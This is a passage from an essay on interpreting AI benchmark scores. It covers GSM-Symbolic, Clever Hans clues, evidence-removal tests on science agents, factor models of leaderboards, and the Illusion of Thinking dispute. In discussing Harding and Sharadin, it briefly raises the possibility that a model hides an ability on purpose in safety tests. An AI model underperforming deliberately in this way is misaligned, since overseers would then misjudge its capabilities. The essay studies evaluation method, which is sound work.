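Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested interpretations statistically. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. If an interpretation is right, a benchmark should rank models much as others in its group do, and less like benchmarks of something else. One benchmark, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or merely because it reasons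 badly.

Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This counts against interpreting high BBQ accuracy as freedom from bias, though it is often the only bias result companies report in recent model releases. The same test can also support a benchmark's intended interpretation. OR-Bench, which is meant to measure whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated far more strongly with its own group of benchmarks than with any of the alternatives.

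The result for BBQ has more than one possible explanation, however. Bias benchmarks often correlate weakly with one another, perhaps because "bias" covers several different things, so there was no firm standard against which to judge BBQ. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same answer format tend to rank models alike, which could account for some of the difference. The method also cannot separate every pair of interpretations. Benchmarks labelled "knowledge" correlated with those labelled "reasoning" about as strongly as benchmarks within each group did, so these data would not reveal whether developers were switching between the two labels for the same test. A general ability that raises all scores could produce the same pattern.

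Defenders of a network can also explain away results that contradict it. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, contrary to the human pattern, then either a benchmark is faulty or the network is wrong for language models. Freiesleben recognises this as another case of Duhem's problem, and would usually suspect the benchmark first. That is sensible while benchmarks are as poor as Bean and colleagues found, but it could delay the revision of a bad network for a long time. Revising the network also changes what "reasoning" means, because the network defines the term. Two researchers with different networks may therefore both be right when one says that a model reasons and the other denies it.

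Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, proposes the much stricter rule that a benchmark fails if a system could pass it without the mechanism that the claimed capability requires. Taken literally, this rules out every fixed benchmark, since a system could always store the answers. It also conflicts with Dennett's view that two systems have the same beliefs if they would behave alike in all circumstances, whatever their mechanisms. The rule is more useful if it covers only systems that somebody might plausibly have built, such as a model that saw the questions in training.

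Kalaitzidis also describes how an interpretation could become immune to evidence. Developers optimise for a benchmark, researchers come to define the capability as success on it, and eventually the claim that high-scoring models have the capability is true by definition. No further result could then count against the claim, but the claim would no longer imply anything about what a model does outside the test.

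Kane's procedure does not itself prevent this or endless retreat, and it has no rule for how much evidence is enough. People who use it can borrow Popper's rule about changed definitions and treat each narrower interpretation as a new claim that must be tested on new evidence. The law firm in Reynolds's example follows this rule. It sets its 3% limit before it opens the test files, and when the tool fails on questions about notice, the firm may not redefine the eligible requests as the ones that passed.

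## What a high score shows: general ability, narrow skill or recall

In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 95 out of 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It may have a general ability to reason about quantities, or only a narrower skill at word problems of this type. It may also have seen the problems in training and remembered the answers. All three explanations predict a score of about 95%, so a tester needs another test, on which they predict different results, to choose between them.

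The table gives invented probabilities that a model would score highly on three tests under each explanation.

| Test | General ability | Narrow skill | Recall of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published problems | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The same problems with new numbers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| The same problems with a distracting detail | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

If a reader starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third, a high score on the published problems should not change those probabilities. A high score on versions with new numbers then lowers the probability of recall to 0.03 and raises the other two to 0.49 each. If the model also scores well when distracting details are added, the probability of general ability rises to 0.75, but if it scores badly, the probability of narrow skill rises to 0.82. Popper would choose the same tests because each could refute an explanation,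 and Kane would choose them because each checks an assumption behind an interpretation of the score. More than one explanation can be true, since a model may recall some answers and work out the rest.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran tests of both kinds on 25 models in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems that required the same steps as the originals.

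GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, at 94.9%. The median model lost about six percentage points, and three models did better on the new problems than on the old ones. Mossel's description of a collapse does not fit these results, but it does fit those from a harder test that Mirzadeh and colleagues also ran.

These results are enough to reject the simplest recall explanation, that a model only memorised answers, for any model that did well. Such a model would have scored close to zero, because a remembered answer is nearly always wrong once the numbers change. Mirzadeh and colleagues favoured a subtler explanation, that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. They noted that even when only the names changed, scores varied more across sets of problems than they would expect from a pupil who understood the mathematics.

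It is unclear whether most of the models really did worse on the new problems. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov for the machine-learning conference ICLR, reanalysed the scores. A model that gets 88 of 100 problems right could easily have a true accuracy between 80% and 93%, so a difference of a few points may be luck. The reanalysis found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, meaning by more than chance would readily explain, and that one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. In a later version of their paper, they defend that choice but accept that the differences are not significant on Ivanova's assumptions.

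The lack of significance does not rule out a drop, because with only 100 original problems, a simple comparison would miss a real six-point loss more often than not. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled results from seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

The new problems may also have been harder. In one original problem a child has 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. From separate tests of addition, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, would get all the sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, although the other 99 templates may be different.

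Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked this on the whole set by rerunning 20 of the models and using a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models. The new problems had larger numbers overall, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, stopped losing accuracy when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. Two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, lost accuracy only when the prompt used the original wording, and the researchers found no better explanation for this than patterns copied from training.

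Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they wanted to measure logical reasoning and not arithmetic, so by their own definition errors in long sums should not count. They therefore cannot defend larger numbers as a fair test by replying that arithmetic is part of mathematical reasoning. A falsificationist would add that two or three small models, none with more than 30 billion parameters, cannot support a claim about language models in general.

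### Irrelevant details

The harder test added a detail that looked relevant but was not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

GPT-4o fell to 63.1% on problems like this. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, fell from 96% to 77.4%, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell from 85% to 18%. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse, so luck cannot explain these results. Several models hardly improved when the prompt included eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of a deep flaw in the models' reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that it also fits poorly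 with the idea that models match patterns, because a good pattern-matcher should have copied the worked solutions.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, offers another explanation for the drop. People who set problems do not usually mention small kiwis for no reason, so a sensible reader might conclude that the small ones should not count. This interpretation is charitable in Davidson's sense because it credits the models with a good reason for their answers. If it is correct, the drop should disappear when nobody could take the added details to be relevant.

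Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the original items, so the post's experiment used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 added a distracting detail to each of 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then judged which details were irrelevant and kept 117 of the problems. It typically rejected details like the goods having had a different price last month, and accepted ones like four of the boys being siblings of some of the girls. On the full set, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models lost about as much accuracy as the models tested in 2024. On the 117 accepted problems, the same three models lost between zero and two points, which could be due to chance.

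This defence is respectable by Popper's rule, because it made a prediction that could have failed. But the filter is a weak point, because an AI model that checks items for ambiguity may reject the very items that confuse AI models. The drop would then disappear whether or not those items were ambiguous. When a second model did the checking, it kept 36% of the items instead of 12%, though the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Giving the problems to people would be a better test. If most adults also left out the small kiwis, the items were at fault. Some of the original failures are harder to blame on ambiguity. One problem asked what a customer should pay now and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview charged last year's prices.

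In a Bayesian calculation, a low score is much weaker evidence against general ability if the problems are ambiguous. The invented example assumed that an able model would fail the problems with distracting details only one time in ten, so a low score left the probability of general ability at 0.12. If an able model would fail six times in ten because the details seem relevant, the probability of general ability after a low score is 0.44, and the probability of narrow skill is only 0.52.

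Later experiments had mixed results for newer models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems with seven types of alteration at increasing strength. When the alteration was a distraction, accuracy collapsed only for the old GPT-4o-mini. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the much harder AIME competition in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download, fell to zero on some alterations. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also reports that leading models lose accuracy on altered competition problems.

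A large drop in score on altered problems is not always evidence of weak mathematical reasoning. All the models in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* did fairly well when the alteration only substituted words. The open-weight models did badly when it distorted the text or encoded it visually, but a person who could not decipher a scrambled problem would also fail to solve it. Under Kane's approach, each alteration needs its own argument that it leaves the mathematics unchanged and affects only what a competent solver would ignore. New names meet that condition easily, larger numbers less easily, and scrambled text barely.

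### Clues in the wording

A model without the intended ability can also score well on questions it has never seen if their wording gives the answers away. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a German horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof. The horse was watching its questioners and stopped tapping when they unknowingly relaxed.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such clues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, moral judgement and formal logic. They trained very simple programs on part of each benchmark to link answers to crude features of the text, such as how often each word or pair of words occurred. They then tested whether the programs could predict the answers to the remaining questions from those features alone.

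The researchers measured success on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a benchmark with two equally common answers, a program that is right 80% of the time gets 0.6. The programs got more than 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, and more than 0.6 on one about corporate lobbying and another about spatial reasoning. They work by counting words, so a fairly good score on the spatial reasoning benchmark does not require spatial reasoning. Kalaitzidis's rule is that a benchmark fails if a system could pass it without the claimed ability. The rule is much more persuasive when applied to these programs than to an imagined system that stores the answer key, because these programs exist.

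It is harder to tell whether language models use the same clues. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 44 language models on questions that the simple programs got right and on questions that the programs got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the first group, with moderate statistical support. The researchers call this inconclusive, since those questions may simply be easier. The programs learned from the benchmark's own answers, so a language model would probably need to have seen the benchmark, or very similar questions, to pick up the same regularities.

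For a falsificationist, the simple programs refute the claim that nothing could beat chance on these benchmarks without the ability, but they refute no claim about any particular language model. For a Bayesian, they raise the probability of a good score without the ability, by an amount that depends on the score. If word counts alone get 80%, that explains much of a model's score of 80% but leaves much of a score of 98% unexplained. Someone defending an interpretation of the score could run the same programs before publishing a benchmark and rewrite the questions that the programs answer too easily.

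### Taking the evidence away

Benchmarks for "AI scientists" give an agent (a model that can write and run code) a dataset and a question about it. A correct answer is supposed to show that the agent analysed the data. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by changing the data and keeping the question the same.

The researchers started with BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions drawn from published studies of gene activity in single cells. Only 22 of the questions could be settled by calculating one statistic from the data provided, and in four of those the data did not support the official answer, which left 18. For each of these, the researchers made three altered versions of the data. The first only shuffled and relabelled the cells, the second removed the evidence for the answer, and the third reversed the evidence so that it pointed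 to a different option. The researchers had decided in advance which statistic would settle each question, and they recalculated it on every version to check that the change had worked.

One question asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". When they swapped its values with those of another gene, PAX7, the data pointed to PAX7, but 11 of the 16 runs across all agents still answered PECAM1. The benchmark counted those 11 as correct and the five that followed the data as wrong.

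Shuffling and relabelling the cells changed the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the same test did. The other changes should have mattered but often did not. The table gives percentages for the five models, each of which attempted every version three times.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after evidence removed | Followed reversed evidence | Correct and responsive to both changes |
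|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |

After the researchers removed the evidence, the three Claude models still earned 77% of the available credit on average. The agents reported that the data were insufficient to answer the question in only 35% of these runs, and in 84% of those they still gave the official answer. Haiku, the least accurate of the five, responded to the changes most often.

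The agents' answers could still have been reasonable. They had to choose one of the options, and a biologist who knew that the other three genes mark other kinds of cell would also have chosen PECAM1. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, credit after withdrawal fell by more than half, and accuracy on the intact data stayed the same. A biologist might also reject data in which PAX7 marks endothelial cells and suspect a labelling error, but most of the runs that kept the original answer mentioned no conflict. Even when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, the agents followed them only 67% of the time.

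Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes to find out whether the agents were unable to analyse the data or just did not rely on it. This cut the Claude models' accuracy without the data from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but barely changed their accuracy with the data. The agents also followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could therefore analyse the data when they had nothing else to rely on, but their original score of 95% was poor evidence of that ability.

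A correct answer is weak evidence that an agent used the data if the agent would probably have been right without it. If an agent that ignores the data is right 83% of the time and one that uses it is right 95% of the time, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of the agent having used the data. Replacing names with codes, so that the agent can't rely on what it already knows, raises the ratio to about 3.5. This makes each question much more informative without making the analysis any harder.

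A falsificationist would also object to the scoring, which rewards an agent for keeping its answer when the data contradict it. A high score is therefore no test of the claim that the agent follows evidence. Having another AI model grade the agent's whole analysis did not solve the problem. When one run followed the reversed evidence and another did not, the AI grader rated the one that followed it higher only about 12% of the time. This rose to 83% when the researchers told the same grader that matching the official answer was not enough.

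On the interpretive account, the word "scientist" combines two interpretations of the scores, and the experiment separates them. The scores support the claim that these agents know a lot of cell biology. They give much less support to the claim that the agents' conclusions depend on the data they are given. The second claim matters more to anyone who hopes to discover something new.

The experiment is small, mainly because Zhang and Li had limited computing and money. They built and checked each version by hand, and every version required a full agent run. The 18 questions are also an unusual selection, limited to those that a single statistic can settle. Every Claude run still got full credit on six of them after the evidence was removed. Zhang and Li also ran four genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, which uses synthetic data and so offers little to remember. Opus 5.5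 scored 42%, Sonnet 5 scored 17% and Haiku 4.5 scored zero, and all three scored zero once the evidence was removed. Four problems are too few to compare the models, but the results suggest that synthetic data can block recall.

### One common factor

Some people who think that a high score shows general ability rely on a pattern across many benchmarks. Models that do well on one usually do well on the others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's results on different mental tests and explained it by a general factor of intelligence. In its simplest form, a factor model says that

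score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = λ_b × g_m + u_mb

where g is one number for each AI model, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that number, and u is whatever is left over. If the leftovers for different benchmarks are unrelated, g accounts for all the correlations between them.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also assumes that each AI model has a single level of capability. It applies the two-parameter item response model to whole benchmarks instead of questions. This lets Epoch AI compare models that were never run on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks together. But the index does not test whether capability has only one dimension. If two models have the same index value but one is better at law and the other at programming, the index treats the difference as error.

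Researchers who have looked for further dimensions disagree about how many there are. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) cites one analysis that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. Zhu explains that the number depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data, and also examines whether benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as GDPval, measure anything that other benchmarks do not.

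The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Zhu counts each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Four benchmarks imitate paid work, and the others cover subjects such as academic knowledge and scientific coding. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79.

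Zhu ran two tests, with hypotheses and thresholds fixed before the analysis. The structural test counts the factors in the scores, including a factor only if it accounts for more variation than 95% of the factors found in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed. It accounted for as much variation as 9.5 average benchmarks, well above the threshold of about 1.8. The next factor accounted for less than one benchmark's worth. By this test, the work benchmarks do not measure a separate capability.

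The predictive test hides one benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other 11. For the work benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its margin of error excludes zero, so by this test the scores contain more than one dimension.

The tests give different results partly because they set different standards. With only 96 configurations, the structural test can distinguish a second factor from noise only if the factor is large, but even a slight pattern can improve a prediction. A claim that GDPval measures a distinct capability needs support from the structural test, which GDPval failed. The predictive test is enough to justify giving GDPval its own column on a leaderboard, because an average of all the scores would lose some information.

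The predictive result has weaknesses, however. It held for the linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than an average did, so the extra information is not specific to paid work. When Zhu hid one work benchmark, the other three were still available to predict it. Hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test of whether they measure something the other eight do not.

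### A factor across models and an ability inside one

Even a perfect common factor would describe differences between models, without showing that any one model has a single ability that produces all its scores. Newer cars tend to have better brakes, headlights and engines than older ones, so the quality of these features is correlated across cars. That does not mean that a car has one general quality that makes them all work.

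Separate skills can produce correlations as high as the ones Zhu found. Suppose every model has 12 skills that do not affect one another, and each skill equals the developer's training effort plus a random amount of its own. If the variance of effort across models is four times the variance of the random amounts, any two skills have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A factor analysis would find one dominant factor, which would be the developers' effort.

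Scores on different benchmarks may be correlated partly because newer models have had more data and better training in many subjects at once. A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's dominant factor. Removing the effect of dates from every benchmark cut the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample is too small to rule out the possibility that the share did not change. Newer models may also have more general ability, and we cannot use release dates to separate this from the effect of broader training.

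A more direct test is to train one model further and compare how its scores on two benchmarks change. If both benchmarks depend on the same ability, training that improves the ability should raise both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote versions of math problems with one extra clause and harder versions with two. Across their 25 models, those that did better on one set usually did better on the other. But when they trained Phi-3.5-mini further on problems with one extra clause, it got slightly better at those and worse at the ones with two. Scores that rise together across models can therefore move in opposite directions when a single model is trained. This result comes from one small model and one round of training, which may have taught the model a habit that hurt its performance on the harder problems.

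A falsificationist would welcome more experiments like this, because if one ability explains the scores, that result can't occur unless some other assumption is false. Zhu also fixed thresholds in advance, as Popper would have wanted, and reports that two of the predictions failed. One was a drop of at least 15 points after the adjustment for dates, and the actual drop was 14.9. A Bayesian would be reluctant to call that a failure, since 14.9 and 15.1 support almost the same beliefs. They would prefer to compare how well one dimension and several dimensions predict new scores, which is close to what Zhu's predictive test does.

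People who hold the interpretive account disagree about the factor. Freiesleben thinks correlations of the expected kind would help justify talk of a general capability. Borsboom would want evidence that something inside each model causes its scores. On Dennett's view, a model could have a general ability without any single part being responsible for it, if treating the model as generally able is the best way to predict what it does across a wide range of tasks. But that too is a claim about how one model behaves, and a correlation across 96 configurations cannot establish it. Establishing it would require testing that model on tasks unlike the ones that produced its high scores.

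## What a low score shows: a missing ability or a faulty test

A student can pass an exam by copying the answers, or panic and fail despite knowing the subject well. Psychologists describe both cases as gaps between competence and performance, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf adapt it to AI in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024). They define a system's performance as how closely its behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and its competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

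Millière and Rathkopf criticize researchers for applying the distinction between performance and competence to models' successes but hardly ever to their failures. When a language model scores well, researchers check for leaked answers and clues in the wording, as they should. When it scores badly, they often conclude that it lacks the ability. Psychologists who test people consider both that someone may pass without having the ability and that someone may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that AI researchers don't do the same because they are anxious not to treat models as human.

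The charge fits academic critics better than developers. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, OpenAI attributed most of a strong model's repeated failures to faults in the test. But that audit was one-sided too, because it checked only failures and so could make the model look better but never worse.

A model can fail a test of an ability it has because the test also requires a different ability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared two ways of testing what a model knows about grammar. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so a tester can show it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The tester can also ask the model which word is likely to come next, but then the model has to report on its own predictions as well. Across six models, the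 direct comparison generally gave similar or better results, and the two methods agreed less when the question was less like plain next-word prediction. A wrong answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the grammar. The newest model in the study was a version of GPT-3.5, so the gap may be smaller today.

Too little computing can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state a chosen number of times before answering. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". Interference between parts of a model can hide an ability too. Researchers who looked inside small networks trained on clock arithmetic found that a network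 could contain a general method of adding while memorised answers still spoiled its results on new sums. A tester who saw only the results would have concluded that it had not learned to add.

Such excuses need support, though. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to say what MNO becomes. Language models did as well as people on these puzzles, but Melanie Mitchell and a colleague found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. The researchers who had reported the good results replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count letters, which models do badly unless they can run code. That reply works only if counting is separate from reasoning by analogy and trouble with counting is what lowered the scores. Testers can check the second condition by letting the model run code.

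### Trying and failing

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin define capability in a way that accounts for such cases. They start from the common view that a model can do something if it does it reliably in some set of conditions. They think this is too generous, because a model that has memorised the answers would qualify. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if and only if, in some set of conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across tasks when that output is best explained as directed at doing X.

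They use "tries to do X" as shorthand, without implying that the model wants anything. They test whether a model is trying by changing the input. If it is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". A model instructed to always output 57 will get the original sum right, but its answer won't change with the numbers, so its success is no evidence that it can add. A model can also try and fail, as it would if it passed this test but always gave a total one too high.

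This makes failures hard to interpret. A wrong answer counts against the ability only if the model was trying, so a refusal or an answer to some other question may not count. Even a failed attempt does not prove the ability is missing, because the definition requires only that attempts succeed under one set of conditions, and that might involve a prompt nobody has written. Since a model can have an ability without showing it, it could also hide one on purpose, a possibility that matters most in safety tests.

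Under this analysis, failures can still show that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators decide in advance what counts as an attempt, using a criterion that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds. They run many tasks in several sets of conditions and discard the outputs that were not attempts. If the remaining attempts fail in every set, they conclude that the model lacks the ability. They must exclude conditions in which the prompt gives the answer away, since the model would then be repeating the answer instead of solving the task. If they care only about a particular product, they can hold fixed whatever its users cannot change, which makes the claim that the model has the ability much easier to refute.

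The kiwi problem from *GSM-Symbolic* shows a weakness in the test above. Suppose a model gets the total right until the problem mentions that five of the kiwis were small. Because an irrelevant change altered its answer, the test implies that the model was not trying to solve the problem, and the evaluators discard the result. If they did this every time, they would be left mostly with problems that the model gets right. As a safeguard, Harding and Sharadin suggest checking how many outputs the evaluators discarded, and distrusting a claim of ability if the model "tries" on only a narrow range of tasks.

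### The "Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a low score started one of the most public disputes about what AI systems can do. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write out long working before they answer. The team worked at Apple and included several of the people behind *GSM-Symbolic*. They wanted problems that were unlikely to have leaked and whose size they could control, so they chose four puzzles:

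- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never with a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a line have to swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
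- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to list their moves without running any code, and a program checked each move. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles but did worse on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero for all of them. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although most were far below their token limits.

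The models failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt supplied the solution procedure. They were also inconsistent between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

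"The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that the reasoning models it tested had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise, and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The paper acknowledges that its puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning. Still, this conclusion goes well beyond the claim that the models fail at large puzzles, and the failures support it only if they come from the models' reasoning and not from the test.

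### An impossible puzzle and a very long answer

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test for the low scores. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, where Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people with six or more pairs. Mathematicians had already shown that these puzzles have no solution, yet the models got zero for not solving them. Lawsen adds that models got zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model doing so.

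This objection was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain the change somewhat evasively, citing a shift in "puzzle dynamics" rather than a mistake. They also reply that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved. Removing the impossible puzzles therefore eliminated some of the zero scores, but the collapse remained.

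Lawsen's other main objections concern the length of Tower of Hanoi solutions. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens cannot list all the moves for 13 disks. One wrong move also makes the whole solution wrong, so even a model that rarely makes mistakes will usually fail on a large enough puzzle. The table shows how quickly both problems grow, assuming the model has the same small chance of a mistake at every move.

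| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no slip at 99% accuracy per move | Chance of no slip at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost zero | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost zero | 0.03% |

The token limit cannot explain the collapse at around eight disks, because a full answer at that size takes only about 4% of the allowance. Lawsen concedes this and argues instead that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, that run should not count, because the model was not trying to list every move. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake in an eight-disk solution typically came at around move 40 of 255. If a model had only stopped early,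 the moves it did list would be correct. They also stopped testing puzzles with more than 12 disks, so that full answers would fit within the token limit.

The grading objection explains more. A model that gets 99% of moves right looks competent at five disks and hopeless at ten, even if its ability doesn't suddenly drop in between. Shojaee and colleagues replied by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's word choices. Its accuracy still collapsed, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a model can make slips without randomness. Their results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly perfect at five disks, are a better answer. If its slips were equally likely at every move, a 95% success rate at five disks would imply about 66% at eight. In fact, almost none of the eight-disk solutions it considered in its working were right, so its slips must have become more frequent as the puzzle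 grew.

The experiment with DeepSeek-R1 also casts doubt on the idea of a fixed threshold. In Blocks World, the model collapsed at four blocks without the randomness and only at 30 with it. A limit that moves that far when one setting changes is hard to describe as a fundamental barrier. Lawsen separately objected that the puzzle's prompt asked for the fewest possible moves while the checker accepted any valid solution. Models may therefore have tried to solve a much harder problem than the one being scored. The published reply to critics does not address this objection.

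Lawsen asked several of the models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, to show that they understood the puzzle. Nearly all the attempts worked, though Lawsen could not afford many trials. Shojaee and colleagues had a good reason to reject this kind of test, because the program appears in many textbooks and a model could produce it from memory.

The two results are compatible, because knowing a procedure and carrying it out are different abilities. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the procedure made no difference, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying it out. Whether that is a failure of reasoning depends on what "reasoning" means. Few people would say that someone who knows how to do long division can't reason about numbers because they made a mistake in a 200-step calculation. But such mistakes matter a lot to someone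 who wants to give a model a long task without tools.

### Changing the set-up

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and running each puzzle ten times. They split the Tower of Hanoi into stages. At each stage the model received the current position and had to give only the next few moves, so it never had to write a long answer that it might cut short. It still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. This is strong evidence against the claim that answer length was the whole problem.

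The change may have made the task harder in another way, because the model had to resume the solution partway through each time. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse still and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

The River Crossing results were very different. The researchers used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. The collapse at three pairs, which Shojaee and colleagues relied on in their reply, was therefore limited to certain models and did not apply to reasoning models in general. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work.

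The model also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easy, though Dellibarda Varela and colleagues present the result as remarkably strong reasoning. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, so every actor is always with their own agent. The solution takes 197 crossings but only this one idea. The result does show that the model could produce nearly 200 moves without an error, so length alone did not make it fail.

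Part of the original finding still holds. Reasoning models of 2025 became unreliable at the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when they worked without tools, and neither token limits nor impossible puzzles explain this. Later evidence counts against the suggestion of a fundamental barrier. Claude, which also writes out long working before it answers, has since helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. That work involved software and a human guide, so it doesn't show how many disks a current model can move without tools. But if failing at eight disks had reflected a general limit on reasoning, later models of the same broad kind should not have been able to contribute so much to such a difficult proof.

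### ARC-AGI-3 under two set-ups

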